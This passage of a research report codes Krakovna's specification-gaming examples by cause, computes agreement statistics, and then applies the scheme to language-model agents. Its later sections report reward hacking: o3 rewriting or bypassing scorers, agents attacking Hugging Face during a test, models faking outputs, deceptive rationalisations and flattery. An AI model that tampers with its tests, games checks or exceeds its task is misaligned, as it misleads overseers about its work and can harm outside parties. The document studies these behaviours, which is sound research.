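Moving an example between environment bugs and reward tampering doesn't change the share of omitted variables under either count. The strict count includes neither cause, and the broad count depends only on whether the coder can name a missing variable. A dispute about Q\*bert therefore matters much less for the omitted-variable account than a dispute about the sorting program that returned an empty list. If a coder decides that the tests were meant to require a sorted copy of the input and that somebody implemented this badly, the sorting case becomes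 tampering under the wider 2019 definition, and the strict count loses an example.

That would be an odd result, because the program never touched its tests. The better reason for the narrower definition is that it matches the fix each case needed. Securing Q\*bert's score would have achieved nothing, since the game itself was awarding the points and had to be fixed, whereas GenProg's target files did need protection. The wider definition would also exaggerate how often these mostly older systems changed their own scoring, which makes it a poor basis for comparison with language-model agents that can edit the files used to test them.

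## Coding a list of 62 cases and counting the result

An omitted variable is the main cause of six of the 62 entries (just under 10%) in the April 2024 copy of Krakovna's list. In 15 other entries, the main cause is something else, but one can still name a quantity that the designer cared about and the reward left out. A broad count that includes both groups comes to 21, about a third of the list.

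| Main cause | Entries | Share | Entries with a nameable missing variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment bug | 27 | 43.5% | 4 |
| Measurement flaw | 22 | 35.5% | 11 |
| Omitted variable | 6 | 9.7% | 6 |
| Unresolved | 5 | 8.1% | Not counted |
| Reward tampering | 2 | 3.2% | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 100% | 21 |

The list has been public since 2018, but a handful of searches found no published coding of it by cause, so this report uses its own. One coder classified every entry. For about 40 of them, the coder had only the list's summary, usually a sentence or two. Nobody has independently repeated the coding.

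The closest published studies classify different material. Pan and colleagues classified nine proxies they had built. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied six categories of reward hacking to their own training runs. According to *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), Bainbridge and Bainbridge collected 751 glitches from 155 video games and tried to assign a cause to 580 of them, using ten codes. They left 23% without a cause, compared with 8% here, so the single coder here may have been too ready to choose one.

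The file in *Specification Gaming Examples* has 74 lines, but two are headers and ten come from line breaks inside entries, which leaves 62 examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) puts the list at over 70. That figure may be a count of lines, or the live list may have been longer at the time.

### Omitted variables, tampering and unresolved cases

The entry names below are the list's own, so that readers can look each one up.

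| Entry | What happened | Main cause | Missing variable, or reason for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko - fleet | Won a wargame with masses of ships that could not move | Omitted variable | Ships able to move |
| Evolved creatures - falling | Tall bodies gained speed by toppling | Omitted variable | Height |
| Line following robot | Reversed along a straight stretch of track to avoid a curve | Omitted variable | Progress along the track |
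| Long legs | A giant walker fell onto the exit | Omitted variable | Body proportions |
| Program repair - sorting | The repaired program returned an empty list | Omitted variable | Keeping the numbers |
| Running gaits | A simulated runner hopped and dived | Omitted variable | A normal gait |
| Eurisko - authorship | Listed itself as author of high-value items | Reward tampering | Falsified a record used for scoring |
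| Program repair - files | Deleted the file of correct outputs | Reward tampering | Removed the reference data |
| Football | Kicked the ball out, so the goalkeeper had to throw it in and left the goal open | Unresolved | The goals were real, and the throw-in rule may have worked as intended |
| Go pass | Passed forever when passing was allowed | Unresolved | The summary does not give the reward |
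| Logic gate | A circuit needed a disconnected part of its chip | Unresolved | It did what its designer wanted |
| Pinball nudging | Nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering a switch | Unresolved | The game may or may not have been at fault |
| Text generator | Wrote obscene text after a coding error reversed its reward | Unresolved | Wrong weights |

The line-following robot resembles the sorting program. It was rewarded for staying on the track, which anyone building a line follower wants for its own sake, and it did stay on the track. But following a line also means moving forward along it, and the reward had no term for forward progress. Such a term would have made reversing a bad choice.

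The running gaits are a weaker case. Distance covered presumably rose, and a designer could have asked for a normal gait, but the summary doesn't show that anything went to an extreme. The same is true of the political cost in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, which was omitted and got worse but wasn't shown to reach its limit.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the contest as designing a fleet that defeats all enemies within the budget. Eurisko did that, which gives some support to the doubt about whether its fleet counts as gaming.

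The logic gate case is also doubtful. Adrian Thompson wanted a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations evolution produced one that did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues therefore classify it as a valid solution. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, so one could argue that Thompson's score omitted robustness, but there is no sign that he had asked for it.

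The rules don't settle how to code the text generator. The literal answer to the third question is yes, because the quantity the developers meant to reward fell. But the program multiplied a sound measure by −1, which is an extreme case of a wrong weight, and the rules leave wrong weights unresolved.

The broad count includes only cases with another main cause, so it excludes all the unresolved entries. Of these, football would be the best candidate for inclusion, since a designer could easily have specified that the ball should stay in play.

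### Measurement flaws

| Entry | What happened | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Circled its destination | Ground lost by riding away |
| Boat race | Circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets | Finishing |
| CycleGAN steganography | Hid details of a photograph in the map made from it | None |
| Dying to Teleport | Died in Bubble Bobble in order to reappear elsewhere | Lives |
| Evolved creatures - pole vaulting | Flipped over on a long pole instead of jumping | Whole body off the ground |
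| Goal classifiers | Moved an arm oddly until a network reported success | None |
| Lego stacking | Flipped the brick instead of lifting it | Brick the right way up |
| Minitaur | Wedged the ball it was carrying into a leg joint | Ball on its back |
| Oscillator | Amplified radio signals from nearby computers | None |
| Overkill | Stayed on the first floor and killed the same enemy repeatedly | Getting past the first floor |
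| Pancake | Threw the pancake as high as possible | Return to the pan |
| Playing dumb | Stopped replicating when tested | None |
| Qbert - cliff | Lured an enemy off the platform again and again | Completing the level |
| Reward modeling - Hero | Narrowly missed a spider and got the reward for shooting it | None |
| Reward modeling - Montezuma | Seemed about to grab a key | None |
| Reward modeling - Pong | Bounced the ball back and forth | None |
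| Reward modeling - Private Eye | Seemed about to capture a suspect | None |
| Road Runner | Killed itself at the end of level 1 | Going on to level 2 |
| Robot hand | Hovered between the camera and the object | None |
| Roomba | Drove backwards, where it had no bumpers | None |
| Soccer | Vibrated against the ball | None |
| Tetris pass | Paused the game forever | Playing on |

Half of these entries add to the broad count. Whether an entry does usually depends on whether the designer had already tried to reward the thing that went wrong. In the entries on the four reward models, the robot hand and the goal classifier, the reward was meant to measure success in the task but measured it wrongly. CycleGAN is similar. It turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, and recovering the photograph was presumably meant to show that the map was faithful.

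The coding has to treat the games consistently. If finishing is missing from the reward in the boat race, then getting past the first floor is missing from the reward in Elevator Action (the "Overkill" entry), and completing the level is missing from it in Q\*bert. Pinball differs because a high score is the whole point of playing, so it is hard to name another goal that the score stood in for.

The Tetris and Bubble Bobble entries both involve PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games, and neither summary states its objective. If PlayFun earned reward for not losing, a coder could reasonably call Tetris an omitted variable, because not losing is worth having and PlayFun did achieve it, but the amount of play fell to zero. The coding here assumes instead that the objective was a proxy for progress in the game, and pausing makes no progress.

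### Environment bugs

| Entry | What happened | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | Braked so hard that the calculated force became zero | None |
| Block moving | Moved the table instead of sliding the block | Table staying in place |
| Ceiling | Snapped out of bounds | Staying in the room |
| Data order - mushrooms | Followed the order of presentation | None |
| Evolved creatures - clapping | Struck body parts together for free energy | None |
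| Evolved creatures - floor collisions | Sank into the floor, which pushed them out | None |
| Evolved creatures - self-intersection | Hooked legs together and slid | Taking steps |
| Evolved creatures - suffocation | Gained energy by suffocating | None |
| Evolved creatures - twitching | Twitched to accumulate simulator errors | None |
| Gripper | Hit a box so that it forced a disabled gripper open | None |
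| Half Cheetah spinning | Pursued forward speed until a number overflowed | None |
| Hide-and-seek | Surfed on boxes, removed ramps, ran away | Staying in the play area |
| Impossible superposition | Put all carbon atoms at one point | None |
| Indolent Cannibals | Bred children as food, since birth used no energy | None |
| Model-based planner | Planned through the worst parts of a learned model | None |
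| Montezuma's Revenge - key | Made a key reappear | None |
| Montezuma's Revenge - room | Stayed in the treasure room collecting points | None |
| Player Disappearance | Made an opposing hockey player vanish | None |
| Qbert - million | Triggered blinking platforms and endless points | None |
| Sonic | Slipped through walls | None |
| Strategy game beta testing | Crashed the game to avoid losing | None |
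| Superweapons | Merged the properties of several weapons | None |
| Tic-tac-toe memory bomb | Crashed opponents with a distant move | None |
| Timing attack | Inferred image labels from hard drive locations | None |
| Walking up walls | Wiggled up walls instead of going round | None |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Kept a sensor active without the intended contact | None |
| World Models | Extinguished fireballs in a learned simulation | None |

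Most of these codes are fairly safe because the sources attribute the behavior to a bug. Lehman and colleagues, for instance, trace the wall-climbing robots to a little-known fault in a commercial game engine. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives some support for the treasure room code. It reports that the standard emulated version of Montezuma's Revenge, unlike the original, stops an agent on its last life from leaving the room for the next level.

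Some entries are less certain. According to the list, the reappearing key may be an intentional feature, in which case nothing was wrong with the game. The disabled gripper counts as a bug only because the researchers meant it to stay shut. The wall sensor would count as a measurement flaw if the third question came before the second, although the researchers attribute the trick to a bug in the environment.

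In the cannibals case, the energy cost of giving birth is a rule of the simulated world, not an outcome that the builder valued, so it does not count as the missing variable.

The ceiling creature is harder to classify. The broad count includes it because someone describing the task would include staying in the room. Sonic and the wall-climbing robots also went where they should not have been able to go, and someone could name "keeping to the course" as the omitted variable for both. Adding them would raise the broad count to 23, or 37%. The broad count excludes them because the game was supposed to guarantee solid walls.

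### How the coding changed on a second look

A first pass through the list had found only four omitted variables (6.5%), along with 23 measurement flaws, 28 environment bugs, two cases of tampering and five unresolved entries. Its broad count was 17, or 27%.

The coder then compared each entry with any longer accounts and applied the rules again. The sorting program and the line follower moved from measurement flaws to omitted variables. The evolved radio, which the list calls "Oscillator", moved from environment bugs to measurement flaws, because its scoring procedure sampled the output for only two milliseconds.

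The broad count no longer includes the Roomba and the cannibals, because their supposed missing variables did not meet the rules. It now includes the line follower, the ceiling creature, the sliding robot and the three games with the same problem as the boat race.

Only three of the 62 main causes changed, but the strict count rose by half. A share based on so few cases can change noticeably when one of them is recoded, even by the same person.

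### What moves the result

| Change to the coding | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 62 (9.7%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| Accept only the falling creatures and long legs as omissions | 2 of 62 (3.2%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| Ask about omissions before environment bugs | 8 of 62 (12.9%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| Ask about omissions first | 21 of 62 (33.9%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| Split hide-and-seek into four cases | 7 of 65 (10.8%) | 21 of 65 (32.3%) |
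| Merge the four reward-model entries | 6 of 59 (10.2%) | 21 of 59 (35.6%) |
| Leave out environment bugs | 6 of 35 (17.1%) | 17 of 35 (48.6%) |
| Leave out environment bugs and unresolved cases | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| Treat the faulty sorting tests as tampering | 5 of 62 (8.1%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| Exclude cases where intended behaviour scores equally well | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

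The strict count depends most on the order of the questions. If the coder asks about omissions after measurement flaws but before bugs, only the moved table and the sliding robot become omissions, because in both cases the rewarded quantity really rose. Some other bugs, such as the wall sensor, would become measurement flaws, which changes neither count. If she asks about omissions first, every entry with a nameable missing variable can become an omission. The resulting 34% is an upper limit because it assumes that each of these variables went to an extreme, which the summaries often don't show.

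Splitting or merging entries barely changes the share of cases caused by omitted variables. For example, splitting the hide-and-seek entry adds one omission (the hiders who ran away forever) and a net two environment bugs.

Leaving out the environment bugs has a larger effect, but omissions are still the main cause of only about one case in six. There is a reasonable argument for leaving them out. Russell's claim concerned objectives, so a defender of the omitted-variable account could say that a faulty simulator is a different subject. But the bugs are on the list because systems scored well without doing what their designers wanted, which is what the account is meant to explain. Krakovna and colleagues also count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification.

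Changing the definition of tampering mostly moves entries between the other causes. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* treats exploiting implementation flaws as tampering and counts the environment's code as part of the implementation. On the broadest reading, all 27 environment bugs would become tampering, raising its share from 3% to 47%. The strict count would lose at most one entry, the sorting program.

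The same post also distinguishes specification gaming from side-effect problems, and this distinction does affect omissions. The post describes specification gaming as cases where the intended behaviour no longer earns the highest score, whereas in a side-effect problem it still does, but bad behaviour scores equally well because the proxy doesn't measure something, such as whether a vase breaks. The sorting program is a side-effect problem by this standard, since a correct repair passes as many tests as an empty list does. The line follower probably is too, because a robot that takes the curve cleanly also stays on the track. A coder who accepted the distinction would remove both from the list.

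The lowest strict share in the table comes from doubting the evidence for individual cases. Only two omissions, the falling creatures and the long-legged walker, have a detailed first-hand account and no serious dispute about what the designer wanted. All of these shares describe one list, and the way cases get onto it is a separate reason not to apply them to gaming in general.

### Agreement beyond chance

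Recounting can show how much each choice affects the result, but only a second coder working through the list can show whether another person would make the same choices.

Suppose two coders sort all 62 entries into "omitted variable" and "other cause", with these invented results:

| | Second coder: omitted | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: omitted | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| First coder: other | 2 | 46 | 48 |
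| Total | 6 | 56 | 62 |

The two coders agree on 50 of the 62 entries, or 81%. But both choose "other" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. One coder labels 14 entries "omitted" and the other labels 6, so random labels would coincide on "omitted" for about $14 \times 6 / 62 \approx 1.4$ entries and on "other" for about $48 \times 56 / 62 \approx 43.4$, a total of 44.7 entries, or 72%.

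Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders actually fill. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.806 - 0.721}{1 - 0.721} \approx 0.31.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The invented coders agreed on 5.3 more entries than expected by chance, out of a possible 17.3. Of the 16 entries that at least one of them called an omission, they agreed on four. The first coder would report that omissions make up 23% of the list, and the second would report 10%.

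Comparing the coding here with Lehman and colleagues' sorting of their own stories gives the same raw agreement but a much higher kappa. Of the 17 stories that are also on Krakovna's list, they put seven under misspecified fitness functions, nine under bugs, and one, the logic gate, under valid solutions. If the logic gate is left out and omissions, measurement flaws and tampering are all counted as misspecification, the two codings match on 13 of 16 entries, or 81%. The two categories are nearly equal in size, so chance would produce only 52% agreement, and kappa is 0.61. The codings differ on the mushrooms and the carbon atoms, which Lehman and colleagues consider misspecified, and the Q\*bert cliff, which they consider a bug.

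This comparison is only a partial check, because the coder had read Lehman and colleagues' accounts and knew how they had classified each story. It also doesn't test the distinction between omitted variables and measurement flaws, because Lehman and colleagues did not make it. The strict share depends mostly on that distinction.

Recent studies of reward hacking by language models often report kappa for their AI judges. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether the reasoning behind each of 491 confirmed hacks was deceptive, and a human annotator, working blind, labelled a random sample of 150. They agreed on 87.3% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.699. Yet GPT-5.5 called 35.4% of all the hacks deceptive, while the human called 24.0% of the sample deceptive, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Two coders can therefore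 have a fairly good kappa and still report different shares, so a study has to give both the kappa and the shares.

Shihab and colleagues report a kappa of 0.847 among three experts who labelled 2,156 training episodes. The researchers had recorded what the agent did at each step, its proxy reward, and a measure of the true objective. Someone coding Krakovna's list often has to guess all of this from one sentence, so they should probably expect a lower kappa.

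### How a proper study would run

A reliable study would start by saving a dated copy of the list and writing down the coding rules, with worked examples for borderline cases. The rules would have to specify what a game's score stands for, when a missing variable counts as one the designer could have named, and how to handle compound entries.

Someone who will not do the coding should then prepare the record for each entry, with a source for every statement. The coders would answer the first questions before seeing the reported fix, to limit hindsight bias. Where accounts conflict, as they do for the Q\*bert cliff, the record would include both.

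Two coders should each code all 62 entries without seeing the other's answers. It would help if neither knew what share the researchers hope to find. They could first practise on stories from the other collections that are not on the list, compare notes and revise the rules, which would then stay fixed. Practising on the list would raise the agreement figure, since the coders would already have discussed the hard cases.

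The coders should also be able to record more than one cause. If the form allows only one, they can disagree about the ceiling creature even when they see it the same way, because a bug let it out of the room and the score had no term for staying in. If they instead answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each of the four causes and then choose a main one, their answers will show whether they disagree about the facts or only about which cause is the main one.

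The study should report kappa separately for each question. A single figure for all the causes could be high because bugs are easy to recognize, even if the coders disagreed about most of the omissions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, breaks down the agreement between its two judges by task, model and prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives kappa and raw agreement for each version of the models it tests. For Krakovna's list, the most useful breakdown would probably be between entries with a full account and entries with only a summary. If agreement were much lower for the summaries, improving the records would raise it more than improving the coding rules.

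Even a careful study of 62 entries would leave a lot of uncertainty. For the invented coders above, the usual approximation gives

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{62\,(1-p_e)^2}} \approx 0.18,$$

so a 95% interval for kappa would run from about −0.05 to 0.66. That covers everything from no real agreement to fairly good agreement. The two coders could narrow the interval by also coding gaming cases from the collections by Lehman and colleagues and by Dharna and colleagues, after removing duplicates and keeping the results for Krakovna's list separate.

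When the coders disagree, they can discuss the entry or ask a third person to decide. They should still publish their original answers alongside the agreed ones, because the agreed answers alone don't show how uncertain the coding was.

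## Applying the same questions to language-model agents

Almost all the entries on Krakovna's list concern evolved creatures, robots or programs that play games. A language-model agent runs commands and edits files, and the tests that score its work are often files on the same computer. Reward tampering should therefore account for a larger share of cases than its 3% on the list, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this. That evidence includes hardly any cases caused mainly by an omitted variable, but several of the studies looked only for exploits of the scoring, so they would have missed many omissions.

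### Eight settings coded by cause

The last two columns of this table apply the same four questions to the eight tasks, or settings, that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built.

| Setting | How a model games it | Main cause | Missing variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Sends the link for rating its work more often to friendly customers | Reward tampering | None |
| Data entry | Invents a summary of a missing article | Measurement flaw | Accuracy |
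| Email assistant | Hides an email that recommends a rival assistant | Unresolved | Not counted |
| Sales | Records an invalid sale to reach its quota | Reward tampering | Limits on discounts and products |
| Coding, easy problems | Passes every test, including one that is wrong | Measurement flaw | None |
| Coding, hard problems | The same | Measurement flaw | None |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picks a wrong answer after learning that it will score well | Measurement flaw | None |
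| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picks a misaligned action that brings high reward | Unresolved | Not counted |

An omitted variable is not the main cause in any setting, and the broad count is two of eight. Two settings remain unresolved because it is unclear what their reward measures. The email assistant's instructions don't mention a score, so a model might hide the email either to get a good rating or to protect its own position.

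In the customer service setting, the ratings are a sensor, and withholding the link from an angry customer is like turning the robot hand's camera away. A coder who thinks the model only misused an ordinary permission would classify this as a measurement flaw.

The sales setting comes closest to an omission. The model plays a salesman who is $45,000 short of his quota on the last day of the quarter. His emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and four invalid ones. Recording two of the invalid sales would be false, because one belongs to a colleague and the other still needs the approval of the customer's chief executive. This resembles Eurisko's false claims of authorship. The other two are to a customer who wants 21% off, when the limit is 10%, and a customer who wants a product that the company is withdrawing. The revenue from these could be real, and the quota has no term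 for discounts or withdrawn products. However, a 21% discount is hardly extreme, so even this part of the setting fails the strict test.

Among the models tested, Grok 4 gamed the settings most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Average gaming rates were highest for the easy coding problems, the revealed score and the sales quota.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the rate of gaming by an average of 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the increase may be larger in coding settings because much of the training used coding tasks. They also observe that models without this training sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. Asking a model to reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models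 compared gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the programming ones. This is weak evidence about the causes, because an instruction is not a reward term, but it fits the classification above. Spelling out the sales rules supplied something the quota lacked, while the programming models still faced a test that rejected correct programs.

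### Changing the scorer

The clearest cases of tampering come from METR, an organization that tests what advanced AI models can do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several programming tasks given to OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program, and it wrote one that looked up an answer the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another, o3 changed how the scorer compared answers so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

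All three cases are reward tampering. If o3 had only looked up the answer, the cause would have been an environment bug, as it was for the image classifier that read labels off the hard drive.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier for the model to bypass and may have given it the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran o3 with different supporting software on the two sets of tasks.

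A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal its answers. Many of them had found no honest solution because their tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. The best code for this case is attempted tampering, but it also involves a missing variable, because a designer could easily have asked the agents to leave other companies' computers alone.

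#### Krakovna's remark from 2019

Krakovna's explanation for why no agent had yet gained control of its reward channel was that agents could take too few kinds of action. This doesn't apply to an agent that can edit files. When o3 replaced the scoring function, it also went further than GenProg, which could not choose its score.

But METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward during training and then did the same in a similar situation.

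The evidence from training is less direct. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models during training. In one passage, a model plans to make a check always return "true". *SimHack* (2026) records training runs in which a model could overwrite the tests that determined its reward, but the researchers had left that opening on purpose.

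Krakovna's remark therefore no longer holds for test scores. It probably no longer holds for training rewards either, although a written plan and a deliberate opening are weaker evidence than a documented takeover in ordinary training would be.

### Datasets that sort hacks by type

Several groups have published collections of hacks by language models, labelled by type. The most useful counts are in *Terminal Wrench*. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) started from 1,860 command-line tasks, each with its own automatic tests, and told models to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task. They confirmed that 331 of the tasks could be hacked, and collected 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A hack can have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column gives the closest of the four causes.

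| Label | What it covers | Hacks | Share | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | 61.8% | Measurement flaw |
| Output spoofing | Makes up the expected output | 1,071 | 29.5% | Measurement flaw |
| Constraint loophole | Keeps the letter of the task and breaks its intent | 849 | 23.4% | Unclear, possibly an omitted variable |
| Structural extraction | Reads the test code or the answers | 529 | 14.6% | Environment bug |
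| Binary hijacking | Replaces or alters system programs | 428 | 11.8% | Reward tampering |
| Algorithmic simplification | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 | 9.3% | Measurement flaw |
| Mutable-input tampering | Changes data shared with other programs | 322 | 8.9% | Reward tampering |
| Keyword gaming | Adds unused code to satisfy a text check | 312 | 8.6% | Measurement flaw |
| Metric spoofing | Manipulates timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6.5% | Reward tampering |
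| Security downgrading | Weakens security but reports compliance | 80 | 2.2% | Unclear, possibly an omitted variable |
| Deceptive rationalization | Presents the hack as legitimate | 38 | 1.0% | None, describes presentation |

The share of hacks that involve tampering would be 27% if the three tampering labels never overlapped and 12% if they overlapped as much as possible. Both figures are well above the 3% on Krakovna's list, but they are uncertain because the labels for altered programs and shared data don't establish that the scorer used those programs or data in every case.

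The two labels that could indicate an omitted variable cover between 23% and 26% of the hacks. Most of these hacks are labelled as constraint loopholes, which are defined in nearly the same way as specification gaming itself, so the true share of omissions could be much lower.

Some cases under other labels may also be caused by omitted variables. For example, GenProg's empty list would count as a hollow implementation, although its main cause is an omitted variable. We would have to check each task's tests to know how many of the 2,243 hollow implementations have the same cause.

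The counts also depend on the instruction to look for hacks. Even with that instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing a different set of models could therefore change the mix of hacks.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with an honest solution and no instruction to cheat. He sorts exploits into six categories:

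- Tampering has the same meaning as here, apart from small differences in wording.
- Leakage, in which the agent finds answers in nearby files, is closest to an environment bug.
- Exploiting a weak check, tailoring work to the visible tests, and skipping required steps are mostly measurement flaws. In one run, a model that was supposed to train a classifier made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the classifier. The automatic check accepted both.
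- Disrupting the evaluation could be tampering or an environment bug, but it earned no credit in this benchmark.

None of the six categories corresponds to an omitted variable, because Thaman chose to study exploits that target the reward or the way it measures success, and left out broader kinds of misspecification. An agent that really completed a task but did damage that no check covered would not fit his scheme.

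Other datasets are even less suitable for estimating shares. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces TRACE, which has 517 coding runs, 249 of them harmless. According to *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines existing datasets, TRACE distinguishes 54 types of hack. Its runs are generated examples, so the number of each type depends on what the generating process produced and the human reviewers accepted.

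*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers wanted hacks from agents doing AI research, but agents that were told not to cheat rarely did, and only in a few ways, such as making up results. To cover more types, the researchers inserted hacks into otherwise normal runs. The benchmark has 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones, so about three-quarters of it reflects the researchers' own list of types.

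METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is probably the closest thing to Krakovna's list for language models. It collects 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, but doesn't assign causes. Omitted variables are likely to appear in the overreach cases, since an agent can finish its task properly and still harm something that nobody included in the score. Sorting these 44 cases by cause would test the omitted-variable account better than counting more exploits of test code.

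### Long and flattering answers

A language model can also game its reward without any tests or files, by giving answers that are longer or more flattering than people need. Whether the extra length can be attributed to the reward leaving out brevity depends on why long answers score well.

Let $q$ be how useful an answer's content is and $\ell$ its length, and suppose that a reward model gives the score $\tilde r(q, \ell)$. When the language model adds text, the score changes by

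$$\frac{d\tilde r}{d\ell} = \frac{\partial \tilde r}{\partial q}\,\frac{dq}{d\ell} + \frac{\partial \tilde r}{\partial \ell}.$$

The first term is the reward for any useful content in the extra text. If answers grow because of this term, the reward measures usefulness correctly but omits a variable, the reader's time. The second term is the reward for length itself. If it is positive, padding an answer with empty sentences raises the score. The cause is then a measurement flaw rather than an omitted variable, because the reward does depend on length but the reward model treats it as a sign of quality.

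A developer can separate the two by giving the reward model pairs of answers with the same content, with one answer in each pair padded. If the padded answers score higher, the fault is in the reward model. A coder who knows only that a model's answers became longer should write "unknown".

Rogero describes a case from OpenAI that includes this kind of comparison. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. A reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that didn't. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which spread the behavior.

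This is a measurement flaw, because goblins raised the score without making the answers more useful. No designer would have listed "few goblins" as a variable beforehand, though one could call it the omitted variable.

Flattery usually has the same cause. Training uses a user's approval as a proxy for helpfulness, and flattery can raise approval without making the answer more helpful. If the reward model has learned to favour flattery directly, a penalty for flattery might cancel the effect, but training the reward model on better judgements is a more basic fix.

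### What a rate adds to an anecdote

Krakovna's list does not include the number of trained systems that behaved as intended. An evaluation counts every attempt, including those without gaming, so it gives a rate. Researchers can use that rate to compare two models, or the same model before and after a repair. Thaman, for example, found exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training but differ in later training. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing the number of correct solutions.

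A rate for each flaw still doesn't give each cause's share of all gaming. Suppose that models make $a_c$ attempts at tasks with a flaw of type $c$, and exploit it in a fraction $r_c$ of them. The share of hacks with that cause is

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{a_c\, r_c}{\sum_k a_k\, r_k}.$$

The model's behaviour determines $r_c$, but whoever builds the evaluation chooses $a_c$. Suppose a model exploits weak tests in 20% of attempts and tampers with editable tests in 5%. With 500 attempts at each, tampering makes up 25 of 125 hacks, or 20%. If the same model instead makes 100 attempts at weak tests and 900 at editable ones, tampering makes up 45 of 65 hacks, or 69%.

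*SimHack* is a real example of such a choice. In one of its two sets of training runs, models can rewrite the tests, so all the intended hacks are tampering. In the other, models see test cases whose answers they can hard-code, so all the intended hacks are measurement flaws.

Tests in which nobody planted a flaw are more informative. METR tried to make its tasks robust against cheating, so o3's exploits were opportunities that METR had overlooked. Rogero also reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had an AI system review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard coding benchmark. The reviewing system judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These cases would be environment bugs under the rule for leaked answers, so environment bugs may still be common with language models, even though faulty physics no longer causes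 them.

Such counts can miss hacks. METR compared two ways of finding hacks on a set of runs by an older Claude model. One found three hacks and the other four, with two in common, so together they found five. If the methods were independent, the usual estimate of the true total would be $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$. With so few hacks, this estimate is rough, and it would be too low if some hacks are hard for both methods to spot.

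Small samples also make some differences look more meaningful than they are. On one task, o3 gamed 80% of 20 runs with METR's original instructions and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 58% to 92%, so the request may not have increased gaming, but it probably didn't solve the problem.

In the Hugging Face case, even the number of attempts is hard to define. METR estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages joined the attack, or 58%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents was at most about 3.5%. The 700 also did not decide independently, because they were reading one another's messages.

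Dharna and colleagues look for surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else, and mostly leave out staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave. Their code-writing model misled an AI judge with false comments, exploiting a measurement flaw that nobody had planted. The case shows that this kind of failure arises in ordinary research, but there is no count of the programs the model wrote without such comments.

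## What a count from a collected list can and cannot show

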